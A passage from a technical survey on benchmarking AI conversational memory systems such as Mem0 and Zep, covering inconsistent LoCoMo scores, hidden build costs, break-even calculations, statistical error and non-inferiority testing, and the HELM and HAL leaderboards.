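Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, collected Mem0's LoCoMo scores from several papers, including the company's own *Mem0* (2025), *RecMem* (2026), and the papers on two other memory systems, Nemori and EverMemOS. They also ran Mem0 themselves. Peng (2026), in *MemoryTax*, tested Mem0 on one of LoCoMo's ten conversations. In the table, a dash marks a setting that these sources don't list with the score.

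| Source of the score | Mem0's score | Answering model | Judge | Questions | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mem0* | 66.9% | GPT-4o-mini | Mem0's prompt | 1,540 | — |
| Nemori's paper | 61.3% / 66.3% | GPT-4o-mini / GPT-4.1-mini | — | 1,540 | — |
| *RecMem* | 58.6% / 62.9% | GPT-4o-mini / GPT-4.1-mini | — | 1,540 | — |
| EverMemOS's paper | 61.0% / 64.2% | GPT-4o-mini / GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini, Mem0's prompt | 1,540 | 3 judgments per answer |
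| Bao and colleagues, own run | 67.4% | — | — | 1,540 | — |
| Peng | 78% / 95% | GPT-4o-mini / Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-4o-mini, Mem0's prompt | 152 | 1 |
| *MemRefine* | 28.3% (F1) | — | None | 1,986 | — |

The scores differ partly because of the answering model. In each of the three papers that used both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini scored 3 to 5 points higher. The lowest figure is an F1 score rather than a judge score.

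Four of the scores, ranging from 58.6% to 66.9%, came from tests with the same answering model and the same number of questions. EverMemOS's developers also used Mem0's judge prompt, but still measured 5.9 points less than Mem0's developers had. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because when Bao and colleagues generated and marked new answers to 1,499 questions without changing the evidence, their overall score moved by only 0.3 points. The software version, the answering prompt and the number of retrieved facts could each account for some of the gap, but nobody has tested them one at a time.

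Such settings can matter a good deal. Bao and colleagues raised Mem0's score from 67.4% to 69.4% just by stopping it from updating or deleting facts. On another benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, they measured 45.3% with an earlier hosted version of Mem0 and 41.3% with a version they ran locally. Peng let Mem0 pass 200 facts to the answering model, while Bao and colleagues usually allowed 20 per speaker. This difference may be why Peng's score with GPT-4o-mini is so high. The choice of conversation is a less likely reason, since Peng reports that accuracy on that conversation closely tracks accuracy on all ten.

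Repeating the marking shows how consistent the judge is, but not how much the score would change if someone rebuilt the memory. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025), for instance, runs the judge three times and reports the average and the standard deviation.

The scores for Zep, a competing commercial system, vary even more. All of these tests used GPT-4o-mini to answer:

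| Source of the scores | Mem0 | Zep |
|---|---|---|
| *Mem0* | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Nemori's paper | 61.3% | 58.5% |
| EverMemOS's paper | 61.0% | 81.1% |
| Peng | 78% | 43% |

Zep is 20 points ahead of Mem0 in one test and 35 points behind in another. Mem0's developers used Zep's hosted platform, while Peng used its open-source software, Graphiti, with default settings. That may explain some of Zep's low score in Peng's test, but not why EverMemOS's developers measured a score 15 points higher than Mem0's developers did. The first three tests also come from people promoting their own systems. None of the four is a sound basis for saying which product is better.

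### Copied baselines

Running a dozen competing systems is expensive, so many researchers copy scores from earlier papers. *EnSIMem* (2026) took its comparison rows from the paper on another system, Memora. *Mem0* reports F1 scores but no judge scores for four older systems, including MemGPT, probably because it copied those results too.

Copying scores from different sources into one table can create patterns that no experiment has found. In the main table of Bao and colleagues, Mem0 scores 66.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 64.2% with GPT-4.1-mini, so the stronger model appears to have made it worse. The first score comes from Mem0's developers and the second from EverMemOS's. Every paper that tested both models found higher scores with GPT-4.1-mini.

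Errors spread in the same way. *Mem0* reports that its system scored 67.13% on single-hop questions, 51.15% on multi-hop, 55.51% on temporal and 72.93% on open-domain. Bao and colleagues noticed that these category scores average 62.14% when weighted by the number of questions in each, although the published overall score is 66.88%, and they kept both figures.

The most likely explanation is that three of the labels are wrong. If the "open-domain" score belongs to the 841 single-hop questions, the "single-hop" score to the 282 multi-hop questions and the "multi-hop" score to the 96 open-domain questions, the average is exactly 66.88%. The same change reproduces that paper's overall scores for Zep and for a second version of Mem0.

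Anyone who copies the category scores therefore puts them in the wrong columns. In Bao and colleagues' table, Mem0 seems to be among the best systems on open-domain questions, a point behind the leader. Its real score on those questions was probably 51%, and the three papers that reran it with GPT-4o-mini reported scores of 38% to 41%.

A weak baseline can mislead as much as a copied one. Most memory papers compare their system with plain retrieval from the original conversation, but they set up the retrieval so differently that a claim to beat it means little without the settings. With GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, plain retrieval scored 30% in Nemori's paper, which used chunks of 4,096 tokens, and 50% in *RecMem*, which used about 2,048. Mem0's developers tried smaller chunks but never retrieved more than two, and got 61%. Bao and colleagues retrieved 15 short passages and got 89%.

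*AtomMem* (2026) reran all its baselines with GPT-4o-mini and used a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a stricter prompt. This makes comparisons within the paper more trustworthy, but its judge scores are not comparable with those of papers that use Mem0's prompt.

### What the cost figures leave out

Before a memory system can answer questions, it has to process the conversation and build its store. Huang and colleagues measured the work three well-known systems did to build their stores and answer the questions for all of LoCoMo. Mem0 made 8,984 calls to a helper model and ran for 11.8 hours, Zep made 7,624 calls in 23.1 hours, and MemGPT made 2,739 in 16.3 hours. Ordinary keyword search made no helper calls and took about ten minutes.

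A paper that reports only the cost of answering leaves most of this out. Li and colleagues, whose comparison of six memory systems appeared in the first section, counted the tokens each system read per query, and their response times cover only the search. *SimpleMem* (2026) likewise uses "token cost" as a measure of retrieval efficiency. Other studies draw the line elsewhere:

| Study | Cost measure | Includes building? | Time measured |
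|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Tokens read per query | No | Search only |
| Bao and colleagues, speed test | None | Yes | Building and search |
| Huang and colleagues, the three systems above | Helper-model calls | Yes | Whole run, without embedding |
| Peng | Price of all model calls except the judge's | Yes | None |
| Rathi and colleagues | Price of the agent and its memory | Yes | Median per task |

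Measuring only the search can reverse a ranking. Bao and colleagues timed several systems on ten histories with 110 questions:

| System | Building | Search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 50 s | 256 s | 306 s |
| EMem | 1,082 s | 480 s | 1,562 s |
| MemOS | 2,592 s | 178 s | 2,770 s |
| MemMachine | 3,104 s | 411 s | 3,516 s |
| Mem0 | 4,025 s | 118 s | 4,143 s |
| EverMemOS | 8,218 s | 1,084 s | 9,301 s |

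Mem0 has the fastest search but the second-slowest total time. Users notice the search time when they ask a question, while the company running the system pays for the total and may have to delay new memories until the system has processed them.

Token counts also differ between studies. Wang and colleagues reported that MemMachine used far fewer input tokens than Mem0. On MemoryAgentBench, however, Bao and colleagues found that MemMachine passed an average of 26,297 tokens of evidence to the answering model, compared with 3,573 for Mem0. Both results can be correct, because the studies used different benchmarks and settings and may not have counted the same tokens.

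Most systems also make embedding calls, in which a small model turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Peng includes these calls in the price but not in the token counts, and Huang and colleagues exclude them from their figures for Mem0, Zep and MemGPT. Embedding is usually cheap per token, but a system may have to embed the whole history.

A token from a small helper model costs less than one from a large main model, so some researchers might convert one into the other at an assumed ratio. A system that uses 1 million helper tokens to save 100,000 main-model tokens saves money if a main-model token costs 20 times as much as a helper token, but loses money if it costs five times as much.

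### How many questions it takes to repay the building cost

If building a memory costs B dollars, each question then costs m with the memory, and each would cost f with the full conversation in the prompt, the memory saves money after n questions, where

n = B / (f − m)

If f isn't greater than m, the memory never pays for itself. In the running example, retrieval costs $0.0085 less per question than full context, so an index that cost $5 to build would pay off after about 590 of the 1,000 questions.

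Peng measured these quantities for Mem0 on one LoCoMo conversation:

| Model | Building | Per question, Mem0 | Per question, full context | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.56 | $0.0013 | $0.0028 | 372 questions |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.45 | $0.0011 | $0.0019 | 545 questions |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $25.88 | $0.074 | $0.117 | 596 questions |

LoCoMo has only 152 non-adversarial questions about this conversation, so Mem0 costs more than full context with every model. Mem0 could cost less for an assistant that answers thousands of questions about the same history. But long-term users keep adding to their histories, which increases the cost of building the memory, and a discount for cached input would increase the number of questions needed to break even.

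The number of questions can also distort latency. On one benchmark with 300 questions, Huang and colleagues report a latency of 234 seconds per question for a system that writes linked notes. The whole run took about 70,000 seconds, almost exactly 300 times that figure. The reported latency therefore seems to include a share of the time spent building the memory, and a user would wait much less than 234 seconds for an answer. With ten times as many questions about the same histories, the figure would fall sharply even if the system were no faster.

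### Plain retrieval in a common setting

Four studies from 2026 compared several systems on the same tests. Bao and colleagues asked whether elaborate memory systems are better than well-configured plain retrieval. Their baseline splits the original conversation into overlapping windows of 256 tokens and finds the 128 windows closest in meaning to the question. A second model then scores these against the question and keeps the best 15.

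This baseline ranked first among the memory systems in six of seven combinations of benchmark and answering model, though some of its leads were tiny. On LoCoMo, it beat the next system by 0.95 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.65 points with GPT-4.1-mini. On LongMemEval, which has 500 questions, it led by 0.13 points, or less than one question. On MemoryAgentBench, it led by 4.5 to 5.5 points.

For LoCoMo and LongMemEval, Bao and colleagues took many of the rival scores from other papers and matched their own settings to those tests as closely as they could, so leads of less than a point are too small to trust. The results on MemoryAgentBench are stronger evidence because all systems went through the same procedure. On a test of personal preferences, the baseline finished third of seven. The study gives good reason to doubt that answering questions about old conversations requires elaborate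 memory, but it doesn't show that plain retrieval is always more accurate.

Huang and colleagues built 11 kinds of memory into the same surrounding program, with the same prompts, helper model and judge. They tested them on conversations and on tasks in which an agent has to act. These are some of the results with Qwen3-32B, an open model. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, in which the memory holds records of earlier attempts:

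| Memory | LoCoMo score | Seconds per LoCoMo question | ALFWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | — | 22.4% |
| Keyword search | 48.7% | 2.4 | 21.6% |
| Search by meaning | 58.2% | 2.6 | 27.6% |
| Linked notes | 45.2% | 8.7 | 26.9% |
| Graph of people, things and relations | 68.3% | 29.2 | 23.1% |
| Full context | 66.9% | 16.3 | — |
| Lessons drawn from past attempts | — | — | 32.1% |

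The graph memory is the most accurate on LoCoMo but barely better than no memory on ALFWorld. Retrieving more entries helped on LoCoMo and mostly hurt on ALFWorld, perhaps because old records distracted the model from its current situation. ALFWorld has only 134 tasks, so small differences there mean little, but the 10-point gap between lessons and keyword search is statistically significant.

The study left Mem0, Zep and MemGPT out of this comparison because much of what they do is manage the store. Two of the 11 methods were simplified versions of the published ones. Each method kept its recommended settings, so the amount of retrieved text differed. The table therefore compares typical configurations, and some methods might do better with tuning.

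### When the model can search for itself

Peng tested whether memory systems still help once the answering model is strong. Besides full context, keyword search, Mem0 and Zep, the study included three coding agents, Pi, Codex and Claude Code, which got the conversation as a file and could search it with their own tools. The costs below cover building the memory and answering all 152 questions:

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
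|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 74%, $0.43 | 92%, $0.29 | 95%, $17.84 |
| Keyword search | 74%, $0.04 | 82%, $0.03 | 90%, $2.0 |
| Mem0 | 78%, $0.76 | 80%, $0.62 | 95%, $37 |
| Zep | 43%, $0.11 | 51%, $0.12 | 87%, $7.4 |
| Pi | 63%, $2.4 | 91%, $0.49 | 99%, $6.95 |

Mem0 is more accurate than full context only with the weakest model. Keyword search is cheaper and more accurate than Zep in every column. GPT-6 Luna with full context beats Mem0 with GPT-4o-mini on accuracy and cost, so a team might gain more from a newer model than from a memory system.

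A memory system's accuracy depends on the model that builds the memory as well as the one that answers. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 87% of the questions correctly from a Zep store it had written itself, but only 45% from one written by GPT-4o-mini. A strong model can't recover facts that a weaker one left out of the store. Many papers change both models at once and report a single model name.

With Opus, Pi's lead over full context comes mostly from a difference in input. Some messages in LoCoMo include a photo, with a caption supplied by the dataset. The agents' file contained these captions, but the text for full context and the memory systems didn't. Of the seven questions that Pi got right and full context missed, six depended on a message with a photo. On the 88 questions without photo evidence, Pi got 100% right, and full context and Mem0 each got 99%.

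The captions may therefore have been worth about 4 points overall, far more than the leads in Bao and colleagues' LoCoMo comparison. Pi's lower cost is better supported, because it read about 10,000 input tokens per question, most of them cached, while full context used 28,900. But the study covers only one conversation, with one run per combination. That conversation fits into every model's context window, so the results don't apply to histories too long for full context.

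### Tasks that depend on memory

Rathi and colleagues give an agent tasks that depend on something it learned earlier, instead of questions such as "Which café does Morgan like?" that make clear what to look for. In one task, the user asks for a small latte to pick up early in the morning. The agent has to remember a remark about going to Blue Bottle at that hour and order from there.

The benchmark has 600 tasks for three fictional office workers, each with about 500,000 tokens of past messages. To check that a task really required memory, the researchers ran it with GPT-5.6 Luna twice with the relevant messages and twice without them. They kept it only if the model succeeded both times with them and failed both times without. These are the results for the same model in an agent called Hermes:

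| Memory | Tasks completed | Agent cost | Memory cost | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the agent | 65.7% | $61 | $0 | 44 s |
| Hindsight | 69.5% | $58 | $27 | 55 s |
| Mem0 | 70.7% | $62 | $35 | 38 s |
| Honcho | 68.5% | $97 | $46 | 45 s |
| Supermemory | 59.2% | $64 | $282 | 53 s |

Supermemory costs about the same as the built-in memory when only the agent's cost is counted, but more than five times as much when the memory cost is included. It is also less accurate. Mem0 completed 30 more tasks than the built-in memory for an additional $35, or about $1.16 per extra task, but only seven more than Hindsight.

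Rathi and colleagues work for Mem0, which has an interest in the results. They published the full record of every run, so others can check the results, and their own table shows Honcho ahead of Mem0 when the agent is Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5. That agent completed 36% of the tasks with Honcho and 26% with its built-in memory, and each setup cost over $1,100 in total.

The selection of tasks makes comparisons between models less reliable. GPT-5.6 Luna can complete every task when it has the right messages, but another model might fail some for reasons unrelated to memory. Comparisons between memory systems on the same model and agent are safer. The histories and apps are also simulated. The agents read everything before the first test, so the study doesn't show how well they handle new information between tasks.

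### What a paper should fix or disclose

Within one comparison, researchers should give every system the same questions, the same source text, the same answering model and prompt, and the same judge. Where a system needs its own prompt or retrieval settings, a second test with the same limit on retrieved text shows how much those settings matter. To let readers compare the results with other papers, they should also report:

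- which conversations and question categories they used, how many questions each category has, whether the text includes photo captions, and any reference answers they corrected
- the version of every system, whether it was hosted or run locally, and how much text it retrieved
- the model that built the memory and the model that answered, with the reasoning effort of each
- the complete prompts for answering and judging, the judge model, and how they counted empty or unreadable responses
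- which scores they measured and which they copied, with the source of each copied score
- how often they repeated the building, the answering and the marking, as three separate numbers
- uncached input, cached input and output tokens for every model, including helpers and embedding models, with building separate from answering
- the prices they used and their date, and whether the total includes failed attempts (Peng reran failed agent trials and counted only the accepted ones)
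- separate times for building, searching and answering, and how many requests ran at once
- the number of questions per stored history, so that readers can calculate the break-even point for their own use
- the individual answers, so that others can mark them again with a different judge

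## Random variation in scores and costs

In the running example, full context got 80% of the questions right and compression got 78%. Another 1,000 questions about similar documents would change both percentages and both bills. Each point on a chart of accuracy against cost is therefore an estimate of both, and a small gap between two points may be due to chance.

### The error in one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between the score on the sample and the score on the whole set. If a method gets a share p of n independent questions right,

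SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is about 1.3 points for both full context and compression. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score, and intervals calculated this way contain the true score in about 95% of such tests. For full context, the interval runs from 77.5% to 82.5%.

If the two methods had answered separate samples of questions, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 1.8 points. The 2-point gap is 1.1 times that, and its 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 5.6 points, so the comparison is inconclusive.

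### Comparing methods on the same questions

The two methods actually answered the same questions. A sample with many easy questions raises both scores, and most of that luck cancels out in the difference. Only the questions on which the methods disagree affect the gap. Suppose full context alone is right on a share b of the questions and compression alone on a share c. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, give a formula for the variance from which it follows that

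SE of the gap = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

With b at 4% and c at 2%, the standard error is 0.77 points. The gap is now 2.6 standard errors, with an interval from 0.5 to 3.5 points, so full context is very probably more accurate. If each method's success on a question were independent of the other's, the methods would disagree on 33% of questions, and the formula would again give a standard error of 1.8 points.

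An exact test leads to the same conclusion. If the methods were equally good, each of the 60 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and full context would win 40 or more of them about 0.7% of the time. Kübler and colleagues use this test, a version of McNemar's 1947 test, to check whether an efficiency method has damaged a model. On 25,282 questions, running Llama 3.1 8B with an 8-bit KV cache and 8-bit attention lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points, over four times the standard error of 0.19. That version changed 9.0% of the results. Another 8-bit version changed 8.7%, but its gains and losses balanced, so accuracy didn't fall.

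Published tables usually don't show which questions the methods disagreed on, so readers can't calculate the paired error from them. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and offers a rule of thumb that the paired error of the gap is usually about as large as the error of one score. For scores of 80% and 78%, that error is 1.3 points, so the gap is about 1.5 standard errors. Methods that run on the same model may well disagree less often than two different models do, which would make the rule too cautious for them. If a paper publishes the individual results, readers can calculate the paired error directly with tools such as the Python library *evalci* (2026).

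### Questions that come in groups

These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks have several questions about the same passage. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error for one set of results rose from 0.44 points to 1.34.

If each group has m questions and the results within a group have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). Suppose the 1,000 questions in the running example come from 20 sets of documents with 50 questions each, and the differences between the methods have a correlation of only 0.05 within each set. The paired error then rises from 0.77 points to 1.4, and the 2-point gap is inconclusive again. The 1,540 questions that most memory papers take from LoCoMo concern only ten conversations, so a lead of a point or two there is less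 certain than it would be with 1,540 independent questions.

Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

### Different answers to the same question

A model can also get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, twice on the same prompts. It solved 19 of 27 math problems in the first run and 15 in the second.

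Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all of this variation. Kübler and colleagues reran Llama 3.1 8B at that setting with the same command, and 1.3% of the results changed between right and wrong. Switching to other hardware and software that should have given identical answers changed up to 2.8%, because rounding errors depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. So a few changed results are not evidence that an efficiency method has harmed accuracy.

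Running each question K times and averaging the results reduces this part of the error:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between runs / K) / n

Miller considers a case where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the variance between runs is 1/6. Two runs per question cut the total variance by a third, and six runs cut it by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, so reducing it further takes more questions.

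Wang found that variation between runs is usually the larger part of the error in paired comparisons, so repeated runs are especially useful there. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, a difference between two models must be about 11 points to be significant if the analysis ignores pairing, and 8 points if it uses pairing. With pairing and many runs, 2 to 4 points are enough.

Even with repeated runs, a small benchmark can miss sizable differences in score. Using invented but reasonable inputs, Miller calculates that for a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the smallest gap the test would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points with one run and 7.5 points with ten.

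### Why a few responses can dominate the bill

The result for a question is 0 or 1, while its cost can be many times the average. Chen and colleagues, in their study of list prices and actual bills, sent 60 AIME problems to three models six times each with identical prompts. They measured how much the number of thinking tokens varied for the same problem:

| Model | Average variation (standard deviation / mean) | Largest ratio of highest to lowest |
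|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 38% | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 2.0 |

The 9.7-fold ratio is the most extreme case, and much of this variation averages out over a benchmark. If all 60 problems cost about the same, a 38% variation in each adds an error of only 5% to the total. Differences between questions matter more. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of cost across questions was over twice the mean on several benchmarks. If the standard deviation is exactly twice the mean, the standard error of the average cost is 6% of the mean with 1,000 questions and 26% with 60.

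A single response can account for much of a small test's cost. When Moon gave 30 AIME problems to Claude Fable 5, the responses cost $0.216 on average, but one cost $1.99, or 31% of the total. Without it, the average would have been $0.155. The average should still include it, because users pay for such responses too. The 95% interval for the average, from $0.11 to $0.37, better shows how imprecise a cost estimate from 30 problems is.

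Agents vary at least as much. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 software repair tasks. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The most expensive runs were no more likely to succeed than moderately expensive ones. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that the spread in dollars grows almost in proportion to a task's average cost. Most of the uncertainty in an agent's total cost therefore comes from its expensive tasks, so a team that can run only a few repeats should repeat those tasks, while still counting each task once in the final average.

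### Resampling accuracy and cost together

Hard questions often take more tokens and fail more often. A sample that happens to contain too many of them makes a method look both expensive and inaccurate, and separate intervals for accuracy and cost miss this connection. The bootstrap, a method that draws new samples from the existing results, preserves it:

1. For every question, record whether each method was right and what it cost, including any repeated runs.
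2. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats. Every drawn question brings all of its records with it. If the questions come in groups, draw whole groups.
3. Recalculate each method's accuracy, average cost and cost per correct answer, and work out which methods are on the Pareto frontier.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the values for any measure form its interval.

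There is also an approximate formula for cost per correct answer, which follows from the delta method that *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) explains:

SE / cost per correct answer ≈ √((v² + w² − 2rvw) / n)

Here v is the standard deviation of the cost divided by its mean, w is √((1 − p)/p), and r is the correlation between cost and being right. If wrong answers cost more, r is negative and the interval gets wider. For compression, with v at 0.5 and r at −0.3, the standard error is 2.6% of $0.0090, and the interval runs from $0.0085 to $0.0094. Retrieval's $0.0033 is too far below this interval for the difference to be due to chance.

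Both approaches fail when correct answers are rare. If a method solves 2 of 30 problems, about 13% of the resamples contain neither of them, which makes the cost per correct answer infinite. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) shows that the usual bootstrap interval behaves like the delta method in large samples, so switching between them doesn't help. *Ratios* (2007) describes Fieller's method, which can return an interval with no upper limit. That may be the right result for two correct answers. Correct answers per dollar is a safer measure here because it stays finite.

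Resampling also shows how firmly a method sits on the frontier. The costs in the running example are so far apart that only accuracy is in doubt. Suppose compression and retrieval disagree on 20% of the questions:

| Method | Share of resamples in which it is on the frontier |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% |
| Compression | about 92% |
| Full context | about 99% |

Whether compression is on the convex hull is much less certain. It is only 0.1 points below the line between the other two methods, so it would be above that line in nearly half of the resamples.

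*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) ran 10,000 such resamples for methods that shorten a model's reasoning. It concludes that the broad comparisons hold, but that exactly which methods are on any one frontier is less certain. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) instead first sets an acceptable chance of error, such as 5%, then collects comparisons between models until it can identify the frontier within that limit.

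### Why the best of many results looks too good

Suppose the team tries 20 settings for the compressor, all with a true accuracy of 78%, and any two of them disagree on 6% of the questions. By chance alone, the best of the 20 will score about 1 point above their average, so reporting only that score will tend to overstate the compressor's accuracy.

An accuracy-cost frontier favors lucky results, because a method can reach it by happening to get a few more answers right or to avoid a few very long ones. Resampling the same questions doesn't correct for this, since a setting that was lucky on the original questions will be lucky in most resamples too. The simplest remedy is to choose the setting using one set of questions and measure its accuracy and cost on another.

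A statistical test can also account for picking out the worst of a model's results on several benchmarks. Kübler and colleagues do this by simulating how bad the worst result would look if the model hadn't changed. One 8-bit version of Llama lost only 0.11 points overall, but its worst drop on a single benchmark was larger than 98.6% of the worst drops expected by chance. This is still weak evidence, because the study tested 13 altered models, and at least one such result would occur by chance about 16% of the time.

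### Testing whether a cheaper method is good enough

Moon registered the statistical plan for comparing Claude Sonnet 5 with and without an effort setting, writing it down before looking at the results. The plan was to resample whole problems, each with all five of its runs, so that 150 responses didn't count as 150 independent problems. The 95% interval is $0.002 to $0.020 per response for the added cost of high effort, and −2.7 to +4.7 points for the change in accuracy. Moon gives the cost per correct answer without an interval because the plan didn't include one.

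The accuracy interval includes zero, but this doesn't show that the two settings are equally accurate. Leaving out the setting could lower accuracy by as much as 4.7 points, and a test with only 30 problems would often miss a loss of that size. If "no significant difference" counted as proof of equal accuracy, an efficiency method that lowers accuracy would be more likely to be judged harmless when tested on fewer questions.

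A non-inferiority test avoids this problem. Before the test, the team sets a margin, which is the largest loss of accuracy it would accept in return for the savings. It then accepts the cheaper method only if the upper limit for the loss (the measured loss plus 1.645 standard errors) is below the margin.

The margin can come from the value of a right answer. Compression saves $0.004 per question compared with full context. If turning a wrong answer into a right one is worth $0.10, the saving pays for a loss of up to 0.004/0.10, or 4 points. With b + c at 6% throughout, some possible results are:

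| Questions | Measured loss | Upper limit | Significant loss? | Within the 4-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 points | 3.3 points | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 2 points | 6.0 points | No | No |
| 1,000 | 0 points | 1.3 points | No | Yes |

In the top row, compression is clearly less accurate than full context but still good enough for this team. With 100 questions, the loss isn't statistically significant, but the team has no good reason to accept compression. Ruling out a small loss requires a large test. If two methods are equally accurate and disagree on 6% of the questions, a test needs about 3,700 questions to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 1-point loss.

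The team has to set the margin before it finds the limit, because otherwise it could pick a margin just above that limit. Moon's results, for example, would pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 3.

Kaplan used an equivalence test, a stricter version which also requires that the new method isn't better by more than the margin. An LLM judge rated answers to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale, and Kaplan set the margin at 0.3 rating points before the run. A 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.01 points higher than the original (95% interval for the difference, −0.10 to +0.12) and passed. A 3-bit version scored 0.70 points lower than the original and failed.

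Kaplan concludes that the 4-bit model was indistinguishable from the original in every subject tested, but the results in the paper's table are inconclusive for two of the five. On difficult math and programming problems, the 4-bit model may have been better by more than 0.3 points, which would not be a problem for users. On Chinese prose, it scored 0.16 points lower, and the loss could be as large as about 0.38 points, so it fails even the non-inferiority test. The Chinese result is based on only 40 prompts, and a company with Chinese-speaking users would need to test more before relying on the 4-bit model.

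## HELM and the leaderboards that followed

Few teams can test every available model on their own questions, so many start from a public leaderboard. A leaderboard has to count, price, time and repeat its tests for dozens of models, and the major ones do this in quite different ways.

### The same tests for every model

In 2022, developers mostly chose their own tests for their models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) collected the published results of 30 prominent models on 16 kinds of task. The average model had results for fewer than three of them (17.9%). The original papers for two major models, T5 and Anthropic's v4-s3, had no dataset in common. Even on a shared dataset, conditions often differed. On HellaSwag, for example, some papers gave scores for models trained on the task, and others for models that saw only a few examples in the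 prompt.

The researchers, most of them at Stanford, then ran the models themselves and raised the coverage to 96.0%. Each test in their framework, HELM, has three parts. The scenario is a task in a certain domain and language, such as answering questions about news articles in English. The adaptation method is the way of getting the model to do the task, which in HELM is a plain prompt with five worked examples. The metrics are what the researchers measure about the results, and HELM has seven kinds:

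- accuracy
- calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right)
- robustness (accuracy when the text contains typos and similar changes)
- fairness (accuracy when, for example, the dialect changes)
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

Earlier benchmarks usually tested accuracy on one dataset and another property, such as toxicity, on a different one. Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of scenario and metric, so readers can see several properties of a model on the same task. One of the largest models, TNLG v2, had the third-highest accuracy on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, at 72.6%. Small changes to the text lowered its accuracy to 38.9%.

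Giving every model the same prompt matters because changing details of the prompt could raise one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%. But no single prompt suits every model, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some models might do better under other conditions. A fixed prompt also rules out prompt compression and most of the other efficiency methods in the first section, so HELM can compare models but not ways of running them.

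Across all 30 models, HELM found no strong trade-off between accuracy and efficiency. Within a model family, larger models were more accurate and more expensive to run, but only some of the 30 were on the accuracy-efficiency frontier for each scenario. Anthropic's v4-s3, with 52 billion parameters, was among the top three for accuracy, robustness and fairness, although TNLG v2 was ten times its size. HELM's main efficiency measure was idealized runtime, which outsiders can't calculate for most of today's leading commercial models.

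### How win rates turn a table back into a ranking

Evaluating 30 models on 98 combinations of scenario and metric gives up to 2,940 results. Few readers will study them all, so HELM also reports a mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each scenario, averaged over the scenarios.

The average is easy to read but drops much of the table's information. A win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 30. HELM calculates a separate win rate for each metric, so a reader who looks only at the accuracy ranking learns nothing about efficiency.

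The ranking also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three scenarios. With only these two models, A's mean win rate is 67% and B's is 33%. Now add two models that trail both A and B on the first two scenarios but finish between B and A on the third:

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% |
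| B | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 78% |

B is now ahead, although neither model's answers have changed. Rescaled weighted sums have the same problem, as the running example showed. A plain average of the scores avoids it, but only if a point on one scenario is worth about as much as a point on another.

### Adding scaffolds and dollar costs

HELM's models answered one prompt at a time, but an agent may call its model dozens of times. Its success and cost both depend on the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control program that turn a model into an agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) therefore varied the scaffold as well as the model and the benchmark. *AI Agents That Matter*, an earlier paper also led by Kapoor and Stroebl, compared elaborate coding agents with simple retries.

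The paper on the HAL leaderboard first came out in October 2025. It reports 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks covering web browsing, programming, scientific work and airline customer service. The runs cost about $40,000, close to the $38,001 that HELM spent on commercial models. HELM covered far more questions for that money because each query averaged about 700 tokens, while an agent in HAL used about 115,000 tokens per task.

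The most expensive run was on the accuracy-cost frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on it in seven benchmarks, GPT-5 and o4-mini at low effort were on it in four each, and DeepSeek R1 was on it in none.

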